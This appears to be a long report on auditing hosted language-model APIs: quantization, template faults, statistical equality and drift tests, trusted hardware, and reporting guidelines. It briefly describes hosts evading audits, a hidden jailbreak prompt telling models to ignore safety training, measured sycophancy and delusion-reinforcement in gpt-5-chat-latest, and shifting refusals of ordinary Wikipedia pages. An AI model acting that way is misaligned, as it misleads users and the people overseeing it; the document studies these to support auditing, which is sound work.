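A host can save memory and money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights as less precise numbers. Suppose a tiny part of a network has four weights and multiplies them by the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. A simple 4-bit scheme divides each weight by 0.1, rounds it to a whole number between −7 and 7, and multiplies by 0.1 again when the model runs. An 8-bit scheme does the same with whole numbers from −127 to 127, so its steps are much finer:

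| Storage | Weights | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, 0.31, −0.12, 0.04 | 1.12 |
| 8-bit | 0.700, 0.309, −0.121, 0.039 | 1.108 |
| 4-bit | 0.7, 0.3, −0.1, 0 | 1.0 |

If the sum were one token's raw score and another token scored 1.05, the 4-bit model would rank the other token higher and the 8-bit model would not. Unlike batching noise, this error is the same on every request, so averaging over many runs doesn't remove it.

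Hosts can also get the settings wrong. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the AIME maths problems 32 times at each host. The median score was 93.3 per cent at six hosts, 80 per cent at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7 per cent at CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, that ignored the requested "high" reasoning effort and ran everything at medium. Five days after Willison's post, Azure's score had risen to 93.3 per cent.

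In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosts with its own copy of each model, run from the official weights at the developer's recommended precision. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning, and the strictest limits reduced its score on hard science questions by half or more. On a test of tool use, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 per cent, while the reference copy scored 37 per cent.

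Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* reports that by late November the combined scores of 15 hosts ranged from 78 per cent of the reference (Google Vertex) to 104 per cent (Amazon Bedrock). In August 2025, Bedrock had been near the bottom and Together AI, now at 81 per cent, had tied for first place. The hosts may have changed, but the test had also changed, since AIME doesn't involve tools. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that even in 2025 a different host came first on each of three benchmarks.

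### Faulty templates and tool parsing

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly a host can misrepresent a model without touching its weights. A developer ran Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The developer's copy produced 218, and he traced the shortfall to three faults:

1. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. Moonshot's template hadn't declared the relevant setting openly, and vLLM discards undeclared settings for security reasons.
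2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template pasted the computer code for that list into the prompt.
3. vLLM expected tool calls to have names like "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", vLLM threw the whole call away.

Fixing the template raised the number of valid calls to 1,007. In most of the remaining failures, the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating the name of an unavailable tool. Moonshot also corrects the names of earlier tool calls before the model reads them. So some of the reliability that customers might credit to Kimi K2 comes from Moonshot's software.

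This affects how to read Moonshot's checks on other hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and measures whether the model calls tools on the same requests as it does in Moonshot's API, and whether the calls have a valid format. These are some results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, tested that November:

| Host | Tool calls | Valid format | Agreement with Moonshot's API |
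|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | 84% on average when repeated |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

The last column is an F1 score, which for two sets of tool calls is:

F1 = 2 × (requests where both called a tool) / (one host's calls + the other's calls)

vLLM and Moonshot's API both called a tool on about 1,086 requests, so vLLM's score is 2 × 1,086 / (1,325 + 1,274), or 83.6 per cent. Repeated runs of Moonshot's own API agree only 84 per cent of the time, so vLLM could hardly have scored higher. Moonshot accepts any score above 80 per cent.

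Nebius called tools about half as often as Moonshot did, which suggests a serious fault. Together's score of 72 per cent for valid format is much weaker evidence of one, because vLLM scored only slightly higher when running the published weights without the Enforcer. The test compares hosts with Moonshot's product system, so a host could fail it even if it served the weights exactly as published.

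In a later post, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI blames many low benchmark scores on users who chose the wrong sampling settings. Its API now forces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. Moonshot also added AIME to its checks, because long answers can expose quantization damage that short tests miss.

### Model equality testing

Benchmarks and tool checks cover only part of a model's behaviour, so two endpoints can get the same score while writing quite different replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the full distributions of replies instead. A researcher collects replies to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a reference copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

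The test needs a measure of similarity between two replies. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which for each prompt is:

MMD = (average similarity of two reference replies) + (average similarity of two endpoint replies) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference reply and an endpoint reply)

If the two models are the same, replies from different sets resemble each other as much as replies from the same set, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the sets is close to zero.

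Suppose the prompt asks for the colour of the sky in one word. The reference copy answers "blue" three times and "grey" once, and the endpoint answers "grey" three times and "blue" once. Within each set, 3 of the 6 possible pairs match, and across the sets 6 of 16 do, so:

MMD = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25

To find out whether 0.25 is more than chance would produce, she can use a permutation test:

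1. Put all eight replies in one pile.
2. Deal them at random into two groups of four, ignoring where they came from.
3. Calculate the MMD between the groups.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the result is at least 0.25.

That share is the p-value. With eight replies we can count all 70 possible deals, and 34 of them give an MMD of 0.25 or more, so the p-value is 0.49. The apparent preference for "grey" could easily be chance. If all four reference replies had been "blue" and all four endpoint replies "grey", the MMD would be 2. Only 2 of the 70 deals would give a value that high, so the p-value would be 0.03.

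The real tests used longer replies and more of them. In simulations, Gao and colleagues took 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and had each model continue them for 50 tokens at a temperature of 1. With 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning that it detected about three in four of the altered models. (Here they built the comparison distribution from extra reference samples. Permutation gave similar results.) But the power depended greatly on the model:

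| Model | 4-bit version flagged | 8-bit version flagged | Unaltered model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

If a host passed the test, that would be fairly good evidence that it isn't running Llama-3.1 70B at 8 bits. For Gemma-2 9B, a pass would be almost no evidence, because the test flagged the 8-bit version no more often than the original.

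### The 2024 audit

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. They used three sets of prompts and counted an endpoint as failing only if it differed from both a 32-bit and a 16-bit reference copy of the model. Eleven failed on at least one set: all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, one of Fireworks' four and one of Replicate's two. Azure, DeepInfra, Together and Anyscale had no failures. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

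Some of the differences were large, with Perplexity's Llama-3 8B about as far from the reference copy as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's replies to one prompt were unusually alike, which a lower temperature could explain, and Gao and colleagues found that the test easily detects a changed temperature. The large difference therefore doesn't mean Perplexity had swapped in another company's model.

Together passed even though it had disclosed that it used quantization. (Liang is a co-founder of Together. According to the paper, no host knew about the study before publication.) So neither a pass nor a failure shows whether the weights were altered.

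A mismatch can also come from the reference copy. The standard chat template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date, but token counts showed that the hosts weren't using that template, so Gao and colleagues switched their own copy to the older Llama 3 template. Otherwise, they might have flagged hosts just because the date was missing from their prompts. By October 2024, Together had adopted the template with the date, so anyone repeating the audit would have needed to switch back.

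The results are more than two years old. Groq's Llama 3.1 8B was one of the endpoints that failed, on a coding task. *DiFR* (2025), which scores a host's replies token by token against a reference model, found the same model at Groq close to its advertised precision. Groq may have changed something, or the two methods may be sensitive to different things. *DiFR* scores are also hard to interpret, because a different template or tokenizer can raise a host's score as much as heavy quantization does.

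### The rank-based uniformity test

Model equality testing sends each prompt to the endpoint several times. A dishonest host could spot the repetition and pass those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt once and doing the repetition on their own machine:

1. Choose 100 prompts from real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and collect one reply to each from the endpoint.
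2. Have the reference copy answer each prompt 100 times.
3. Give every reply a score for how surprising the reference model finds it. At each step the reference model ranks all possible tokens, with 1 for the most probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply, so a reply that always uses the top token scores 0.
4. For each prompt, find where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If 62 are lower and none are equal, its position is 0.62. A random number breaks ties.
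5. Check whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the models match, the positions should be evenly spread, because the endpoint's reply is just one more reply from the same source and is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. If the host runs a damaged model that picks odd tokens too often, the positions cluster near 1. If the host secretly lowered the temperature, they would shift towards 0.

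The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which compares the sorted positions r₁ to rₙ with evenly spaced points:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

A large value means the positions are unevenly spread. The 100 requests look like ordinary traffic to the host. Zhu and colleagues haven't tried the method against a host that knows about it and reroutes the prompts most likely to expose the host.

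They simulated hosts that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to an altered model. This is the average power over all those shares, with 100 requests per test:

| Alteration | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
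| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt (Gemma and Mistral) | 86–90% | 75–82% |

Both tests raise a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time, and neither could detect the 8-bit version of Gemma. They were best at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety training, even though the prompt left the weights unchanged. A researcher who gets a positive result should therefore suspect hidden instructions at least as much as quantization.

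Zhu and colleagues also tested a few live hosts. Both methods flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita and cleared Gemma 2 9B at Nebius. They disagreed about Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, which the MMD test flagged every time and the rank-based test flagged 19 per cent of the time. The results differed because each reply was missing a space at the start, which shifted every later character by one place. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model only 21 per cent of the time.

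### Where the tests fail

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the main methods against hosts that save money and might also try to avoid detection. Most of the methods failed to detect mild quantization. Classifiers trained to tell a model's replies from those of its 8-bit version were about 49 to 52 per cent accurate, which is no better than guessing. Similar classifiers can tell different companies' models apart about 98 per cent of the time.

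Benchmarks were little better at detecting a substituted model. On MMLU, an 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B scored 77.8 per cent and the original scored 78.2. On GPQA Diamond, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2 against 29.6. A host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Random mixing is harder still to detect. For two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the MMD test was good at detecting an 8-bit version that answered everything. When the 8-bit version supplied only 20 per cent of the replies, the test's power fell to about 5 per cent, the false alarm rate. The MMD is a squared distance, so if a share s of replies comes from the substitute:

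MMD of the mixture = s² × MMD of the substitute

At 20 per cent, only 4 per cent of the original signal is left (0.2²). A researcher could make up for this by collecting many more replies, but that costs more and makes the audit easier to notice.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) is somewhat more optimistic about detecting quantization. It reports that an audit can detect a 4-bit version of a model served in place of the 16-bit one if the prompts suit the model, and that detection gets easier with larger models. The audit raised no false alarm in a control comparison of two identical 16-bit set-ups. The paper doesn't claim a general rule, because success depended on both the prompts and the model.

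Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the best evidence available from software alone. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, and quantization changes them even when the text stays the same. However, they also vary a little between chips and serving programs, and testers can use them only if the host returns them. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the top 20 tokens, Together for one token, and Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock for none. A host that wanted to hide a substitution could stop returning them.

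A researcher also can't just switch to greedy decoding and look for identical text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts using greedy decoding, and the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

### Trusted hardware

For these reasons, Cai and colleagues favour a hardware check. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The hardware can certify which software and weights are loaded into it, so the customer doesn't have to infer them from replies. Mixing models or treating test questions differently would no longer work if every request had to go through the sealed area.

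The slowdown seems tolerable. With a small Llama model on one recent Nvidia chip and 64 simultaneous requests, the sealed version produced 3 per cent fewer tokens per second and took 16 per cent longer to start replying. Cai and colleagues didn't measure the effect on a model that needs many chips.

The main obstacle to hardware attestation is that customers can't set it up themselves. The host has to buy suitable hardware, run its service inside it and let customers check the result. Somebody also has to publish a fingerprint of the official weights, and the serving software has to be open to inspection, because attestation would still succeed if that software used a faulty chat template. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

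### Closed models

Neither the MMD test nor the rank-based test can identify a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, because outside researchers have no reference copy. They can't run the rank-based test at all without one, since the reference model has to score every reply.

The MMD test needs only text, so a researcher could still compare two endpoints, such as Claude on Anthropic's API and on Amazon Bedrock. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, which included five OpenAI models, the test always distinguished different models, except for some pairs within the Llama family. But if the two endpoints differed, she couldn't tell which was running the official weights, or whether they differed only in a hidden instruction. Even if they matched, both could be running the same quantized version. She could also compare an endpoint's replies with its own earlier ones to detect changes, but she still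 wouldn't know what it was serving originally.

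## Repeated tests of the same product or endpoint over months

In the best-known study of change over time, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1. These are GPT-4's results in the revised version of October 2023:

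| Task | What counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" | Correct answer | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answer | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion surveys | Direct answer | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Questions that combine several facts | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Writing code | Runs exactly as given | 52.0% | 10.0% |
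| US medical licensing exam | Correct answer | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Visual puzzles | Exact match | 24.6% | 27.2% |

The prime-number test caused the most argument. In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Many users who already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money took the result as proof.

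### Changed behaviour or lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a model could score 100 per cent on that test by always answering "prime". They tested both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, and the March version nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "composite". In the replies Chen and colleagues published, the March version listed the possible factors but did no division before answering that none of them divided the number. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could do the task, and that fine-tuning had probably changed which answer GPT-4 gave by default.

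They distinguish a model's capabilities, which come from the long first stage of training, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning can change cheaply and often. On this view, a sudden loss of capabilities between March and June was unlikely from the start.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, and the figures in the table come from this larger test. The March version got 97.6 per cent of the primes and 70.4 per cent of the composites right, which is better than guessing. But about two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range they used, are even or end in 5, and a model can spot those from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version may therefore have recognised the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest, which would fit both results.

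The June version also stopped writing out its reasoning when the prompt asked for it step by step, and GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Asking for steps had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent, but it made almost no difference in June (51.0 and 51.1). Chen and colleagues suggest that a decline in following instructions explains several of the changes. This claim is about behaviour, so it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well. Showing that the June version had lost an ability would have required getting it to write out its steps and finding that it still failed.

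The code result has a similar weakness. The June version of GPT-4 added text around its code, which the test counted as a failure whether or not the code was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor accept, though, that for a developer whose program ran the reply directly, the effect was the same as if GPT-4 could no longer write working code.

The study shows how much a researcher's results could shift if she used an alias that moved from one snapshot to the other. OpenAI had labelled the two snapshots as different versions, so the change between them wasn't secret.

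### The reversal of gpt-5-chat-latest

In the Princeton study of troubled users, Kirgis and colleagues found a shift of this kind under a single model name. They compared their API runs from early October 2025 with mid-August runs from SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted. Both sets of runs used the same 14 opening messages. gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much negative behaviour (such as sycophancy or reinforcing delusions) as positive in August, but much more positive than negative behaviour in October.

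Kirgis and colleagues describe the October imbalance as similar in size to August's but in the opposite direction, based on GPT-5's grading of both sets. Their human graders found about 2.6 times as much positive behaviour as negative in the October replies, so "tenfold" may overstate the October imbalance.

Different teams made the two sets of runs, although SpiralBench's creator, Sam Paech, is also an author of the Princeton paper. The set-up could also have changed. Moonshot released a new version of Kimi K2, the model that played the user, in September. But chatgpt-4o-latest behaved about the same in both sets, and a different set-up or simulated user should probably have affected it too. The most likely explanation is therefore a real change behind gpt-5-chat-latest, even with only 14 conversations in each set.

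Kirgis and colleagues write that behaviour changed although the version stayed the same. But OpenAI describes gpt-5-chat-latest as an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the version may well have changed. Two sets of runs also can't show whether the change happened in one day or gradually.

### AI Watchman

Regular tests can date a change more closely. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that checks for changes in refusals. It covers 421 topics, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 from research on censorship in China. The system uses fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics, so later edits can't affect the results. It sends each page to a model after the words "repeat after me:" and records whether the model refuses.

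In summer 2025 they ran this every two weeks on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's API, the last in both English and Chinese. They also ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier, every week. Refusal rates were between 1.2 per cent (GPT-5) and 3.9 per cent (GPT-4.1). Two changes stood out:

- Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. GPT-5's did not rise.
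- In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0 to 20 per cent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 per cent soon afterwards.

These percentages are based on very few pages. The jump from 0 to 20 per cent came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". With 421 topics and several models, a few topics could easily jump this much by chance.

Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by sending some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular runs. If a page has a constant 75 per cent chance of refusal, two single runs will give different results 37.5 per cent of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), and each difference will look like a change of policy. Dai and colleagues conclude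 that abortion refusals probably did increase, but they ran all the repeats after the rise, so they have no equally good measurement from before it.

They also mention that Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication that week, but acknowledge that any link is speculation. GPT-5 sometimes returns an error code when it blocks a prompt, but it refused the two abortion pages in words, citing things like "detailed medical instructions or dosages". This is slight evidence that the refusals didn't come from a filter that blocks requests, but it doesn't show which other layer produced them.

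Changes in the measuring software can look like drift too. GPT-4.1's refusals often gave the page's length as the reason, and from 15 August the software shortened such pages and tried again, which by itself would lower the refusal rate. GPT-5's refusals were also worded differently from GPT-4.1's, so Dai and colleagues had to write a new list of phrases to search for. The old list would have missed many of GPT-5's refusals.

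Running everything weekly for a year would cost roughly $11,000 to $14,000, and repeating each prompt 100 times would multiply that by 100.

### Cheaper ways to detect a change

Checking only whether an endpoint has changed can cost far less. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its log-probabilities. Because these vary from request to request, the researchers average each token's log-probability over many requests and test whether the averages have changed. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

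A newer method needs only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which a model's two most probable first tokens are almost tied. If the gap between their raw scores is Δ, the first token's probability at temperature T is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

Suppose two tokens have exactly equal logits, and a small update opens a gap of 0.02 between them. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises only from 50 to 50.5 per cent, which would take tens of thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88 per cent. At exactly zero, the softmax formula doesn't apply and the token with the highest logit is chosen, but small numerical differences between requests still change which token that is when two are nearly tied. If an update widens the gap beyond this noise, the same token is chosen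 every time.

The method, which they call B3IT, works like this:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five whose first token varied.
2. Send each of these 50 times and record how often each first token appears.
3. Later, send each one three times and compare the new frequencies with the old ones.

The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in frequency:

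distance = ½ × Σ |old frequency − new frequency|

If a prompt used to produce "Yes" and "The" equally often and now produces "The" three times out of three, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. On one prompt this is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model would give the same token three times in a row 25 per cent of the time. With five independent, evenly split prompts, an unchanged model would do so on all five about one time in a thousand (0.25⁵).

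Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine small open models that they had altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.90, meaning that an altered model showed a larger distance than an unaltered one 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even for models fine-tuned on a single example, the AUC was 0.87. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. For the same money, a temperature-zero version of Gao and colleagues' test had an AUC of 0.61, and reaching 0.88 would cost $67 a year.

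The experiments didn't include new system prompts or filters, so the 90 per cent doesn't apply to those.

Both methods have also run on live endpoints:

| | Log-probabilities | Near-tied prompts (B3IT) |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints monitored | 189, hourly | 53, daily |
| Period | Over four months in 2025 | 23 days in early 2026 |
| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |
| Changes per endpoint per year | 0.86 | About 2.4 |

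The two rates aren't comparable, because the second study kept mostly cheap endpoints and used a different rule for what counts as a change. The first study found 37 changes, 34 of them affecting open-weight models, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The lack of detected changes at OpenAI is some reason to doubt that new weights caused GPT-4.1's jump in refusals about Israel, since Chauvin and colleagues were querying GPT-4.1 around that time. However, they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and a change in how a model handles one subject might barely affect its reply to "x".

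Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints with B3IT and found usable prompts on about three-quarters of them. The method needs a temperature near zero and a visible first token, so it is poorly suited to models that don't accept a temperature setting, such as GPT-6 Astra. These requirements make many of the models that researchers most want to monitor the hardest to check cheaply.

### What a detected change leaves open

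An alarm from either method could result from new weights, quantization, an added instruction, a new chat template or different chips. The hosts seldom identify the cause. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Researchers can sometimes narrow down the cause from the data. On one endpoint at Chutes, another host, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. If the API's records show more input tokens for the same prompt than before, the provider may have added instructions or changed the template. For an open model, a researcher can check whether other hosts changed on the same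 day. If only one did, the likely cause is its own software or copy of the weights.

An alarm also doesn't show that a study's results have changed. A method that can detect one step of fine-tuning will detect many updates that make no difference to refusals or test scores. These methods can also miss changes that do affect results, because they check only the first token. A provider could make replies shorter, or add a filter for one subject, without changing the first token of the reply to "x". A researcher should rerun her own questions after an alarm, and some of them from time to time even without one.

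### Snapshots and retired models

Using a dated snapshot instead of an alias keeps a study from being switched to a different model when the provider updates the alias. The provider can still change hidden instructions, classifiers or serving software. Anthropic's faults in 2025, for example, involved changes to serving software. People who study a chat app normally can't choose a snapshot.

Providers also retire snapshots. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI made research on its API hard to reproduce by keeping snapshots for only a few months. Once a provider retires a model, other researchers can recheck the saved replies but can't ask it anything new. Narayanan and Kapoor could not have tested the March snapshot of GPT-4 on their composite numbers if OpenAI had already retired it.

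Sometimes an old model name continues to work but leads to a different model. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. Together announced this in its changelog, and it was one of the eight changes that B3IT detected. A redirect is easier to miss than an error message, so anyone who reran an old study that week without reading the changelog could have reported a failed replication without having tested the original model.

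With open weights, she could run the original Mistral model from a saved copy, although she would have to reconstruct the host's template and settings. With a closed model, she can only try its successor. If the successor behaves the same way, the finding applies to more than one model. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the behaviour disappeared with the old model.

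## Surveys of published studies and rules for designing new ones

Readers can work out which layers may have affected a result only if the authors describe how they reached the model, and in medicine most authors leave much of this out. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, checked 246 radiology papers published between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2024. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, checked 137 papers from a search in October 2023, nearly all of them about ChatGPT. These are the shares of papers that gave each detail:

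| Detail | Radiology | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 27.6% | 0.7% (one paper) |
| Date of the queries | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Number of attempts or queries | 22.8% | 35.0% |
| Temperature and similar settings | 16.7% (13.8% in one passage) | None in full |

The gap in the first row may come from the counting rules, because Huo and colleagues counted only papers that fully described the version. They also found that only 23.4 per cent of papers reported on the use of separate chat windows.

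Only a quarter of the 246 radiology papers mentioned whether the researchers had used an API, so for many of the rest it may be unclear whether they tested an API endpoint or an app. Just 51 papers reported asking a question more than once, and 28 of those analysed how well the replies agreed.

*Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies and found that only one reported its system prompt, an item Suh and colleagues didn't count. That study was also the only one to cite a reporting guideline. Of the 31 studies reviewed in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, 23 gave enough detail to reproduce their prompts, but only 3 fully reported settings such as temperature. According to the review, differences in performance between studies may partly reflect unreported settings.

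A good quality rating doesn't guarantee that a study can be repeated. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* rated 10 of 14 studies as high quality and none as low, although 5 of the 14 didn't disclose their prompting strategy and 9 had no data availability statement.

All of these reviews cover medicine, and the two largest cover papers from 2024 or earlier. Psychologists and computer scientists may report more or less than doctors do.

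### What the reporting guidelines cover

Medical researchers have at least two reporting checklists for this kind of work. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 items for biomedical studies in general. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a 12-item checklist for studies that query chatbots and evaluate their health advice. A group of 531 clinicians, researchers, editors and others rated candidate items for CHART, and a panel of 48 people then settled the final list.

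| Layer or detail | CHART | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, version and last update of both model and chatbot | Name, version and last date of training |
| Access surface | Yes | "API" appears only as an example |
| Date | Day, month and year, with city and country | For closed models |
| User's prompts | In full | How the researchers developed them |
| Earlier conversation | Whether each prompt had its own chat | No item |
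| Sampling settings | If the researchers changed them | Yes |
| Replies | All of them | Type of output before and after processing |
| Repeated runs | Any check of reproducibility | Consistency, as part of prompt design |
| System prompt | No separate item | No separate item |
| Account and memory | Only a count of subscriptions, in a diagram | No item |
| Routers, filters and fallback models | No item | No item |

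Both checklists cover what researchers choose themselves better than what the provider adds. Authors can report their subscription, whether memory was on, and the model name returned with the reply, but not a hidden router.

Gallifant and colleagues use "LLM" for both models and chatbots, so researchers can easily follow their checklist without saying which one they tested. The CHART Collaborative is more careful. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), its long explanation of the CHART checklist, describes the subject of such studies as an "ensemble" of chatbot and model. But it also says that researchers who use an API are still using the chatbot component, which blurs the difference between an app and a bare API call.

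An invented example in the same article shows how researchers can complete every item on the checklist and still misidentify what they studied. The imaginary researchers report a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and a temperature of 0.8, but say they used ChatGPT's website, where they could neither set that temperature nor confirm the snapshot. The Collaborative warns that its examples illustrate the checklist and shouldn't be taken as examples of good method.

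Suh and colleagues tested whether the TRIPOD-LLM checklist, published in July 2024, had improved reporting. The share of radiology papers that gave an exact model version rose only from 26.6 to 28.7 per cent, and the share that gave full prompts fell from 51.6 to 30.3 per cent. This is a weak test of the checklist because the later papers all came out within about five months of it, and many of their experiments had probably finished before it was available.

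*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) provides a broader set of rules for software engineers. It covers the model's version, configuration and customisations, and also recommends publishing session traces and running an open model as a baseline. Traces are especially useful for agents, since a record of what the software sent and received can reveal a dropped instruction that the final answer would not. Later researchers can still run the open baseline after a provider has retired the closed model.

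### Matching the design to the claim

A complete methods section can't rescue a claim about the wrong subject. The candidate subjects described earlier need different evidence:

| Claim | Design it needs | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "These weights tend to do this" | A local copy, or at least several configurations of one snapshot, with repeated sampling | Whether the tendency survives instructions nobody tried |
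| "This endpoint does this" | A dated snapshot, stated instructions and settings, repeated runs | What the provider adds unseen |
| "Users of this app meet this" | The app itself, several accounts, repeated runs on stated dates | Which layer is responsible, and what people on other plans get |
| "This instruction causes it" | Two conditions that differ only in the instruction, run at the same time | Whether it has the same effect in another product |
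| "The product changed" | The same questions, repeated enough times before and after | Whether the weights changed |

A researcher with a closed model can't fully meet the first row, because all her configurations may share a filter or hidden instruction.

### A crossed experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether telling a chatbot to answer only when certain makes it less accurate on questions about medicines, and whether the effect is the same in the app as through the API. She compares instruction A, "Answer briefly", with instruction B, "Answer briefly, and only if you are certain". She tests each instruction in the app and through the API, which makes four conditions.

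Through the API, each instruction is the whole of her system prompt. In the app she can't replace the hidden system prompt, so she enters each instruction in the field for custom instructions, where it adds to whatever the company supplies. She then does the following:

1. For each question, she prepares four new chats or requests, with memory and search switched off.
2. She sends all four within seconds of one another, as Wang and colleagues did, and spreads the questions over busy and quiet hours.
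3. She swaps the instructions between accounts, so that a hidden test group can't affect only one of them.
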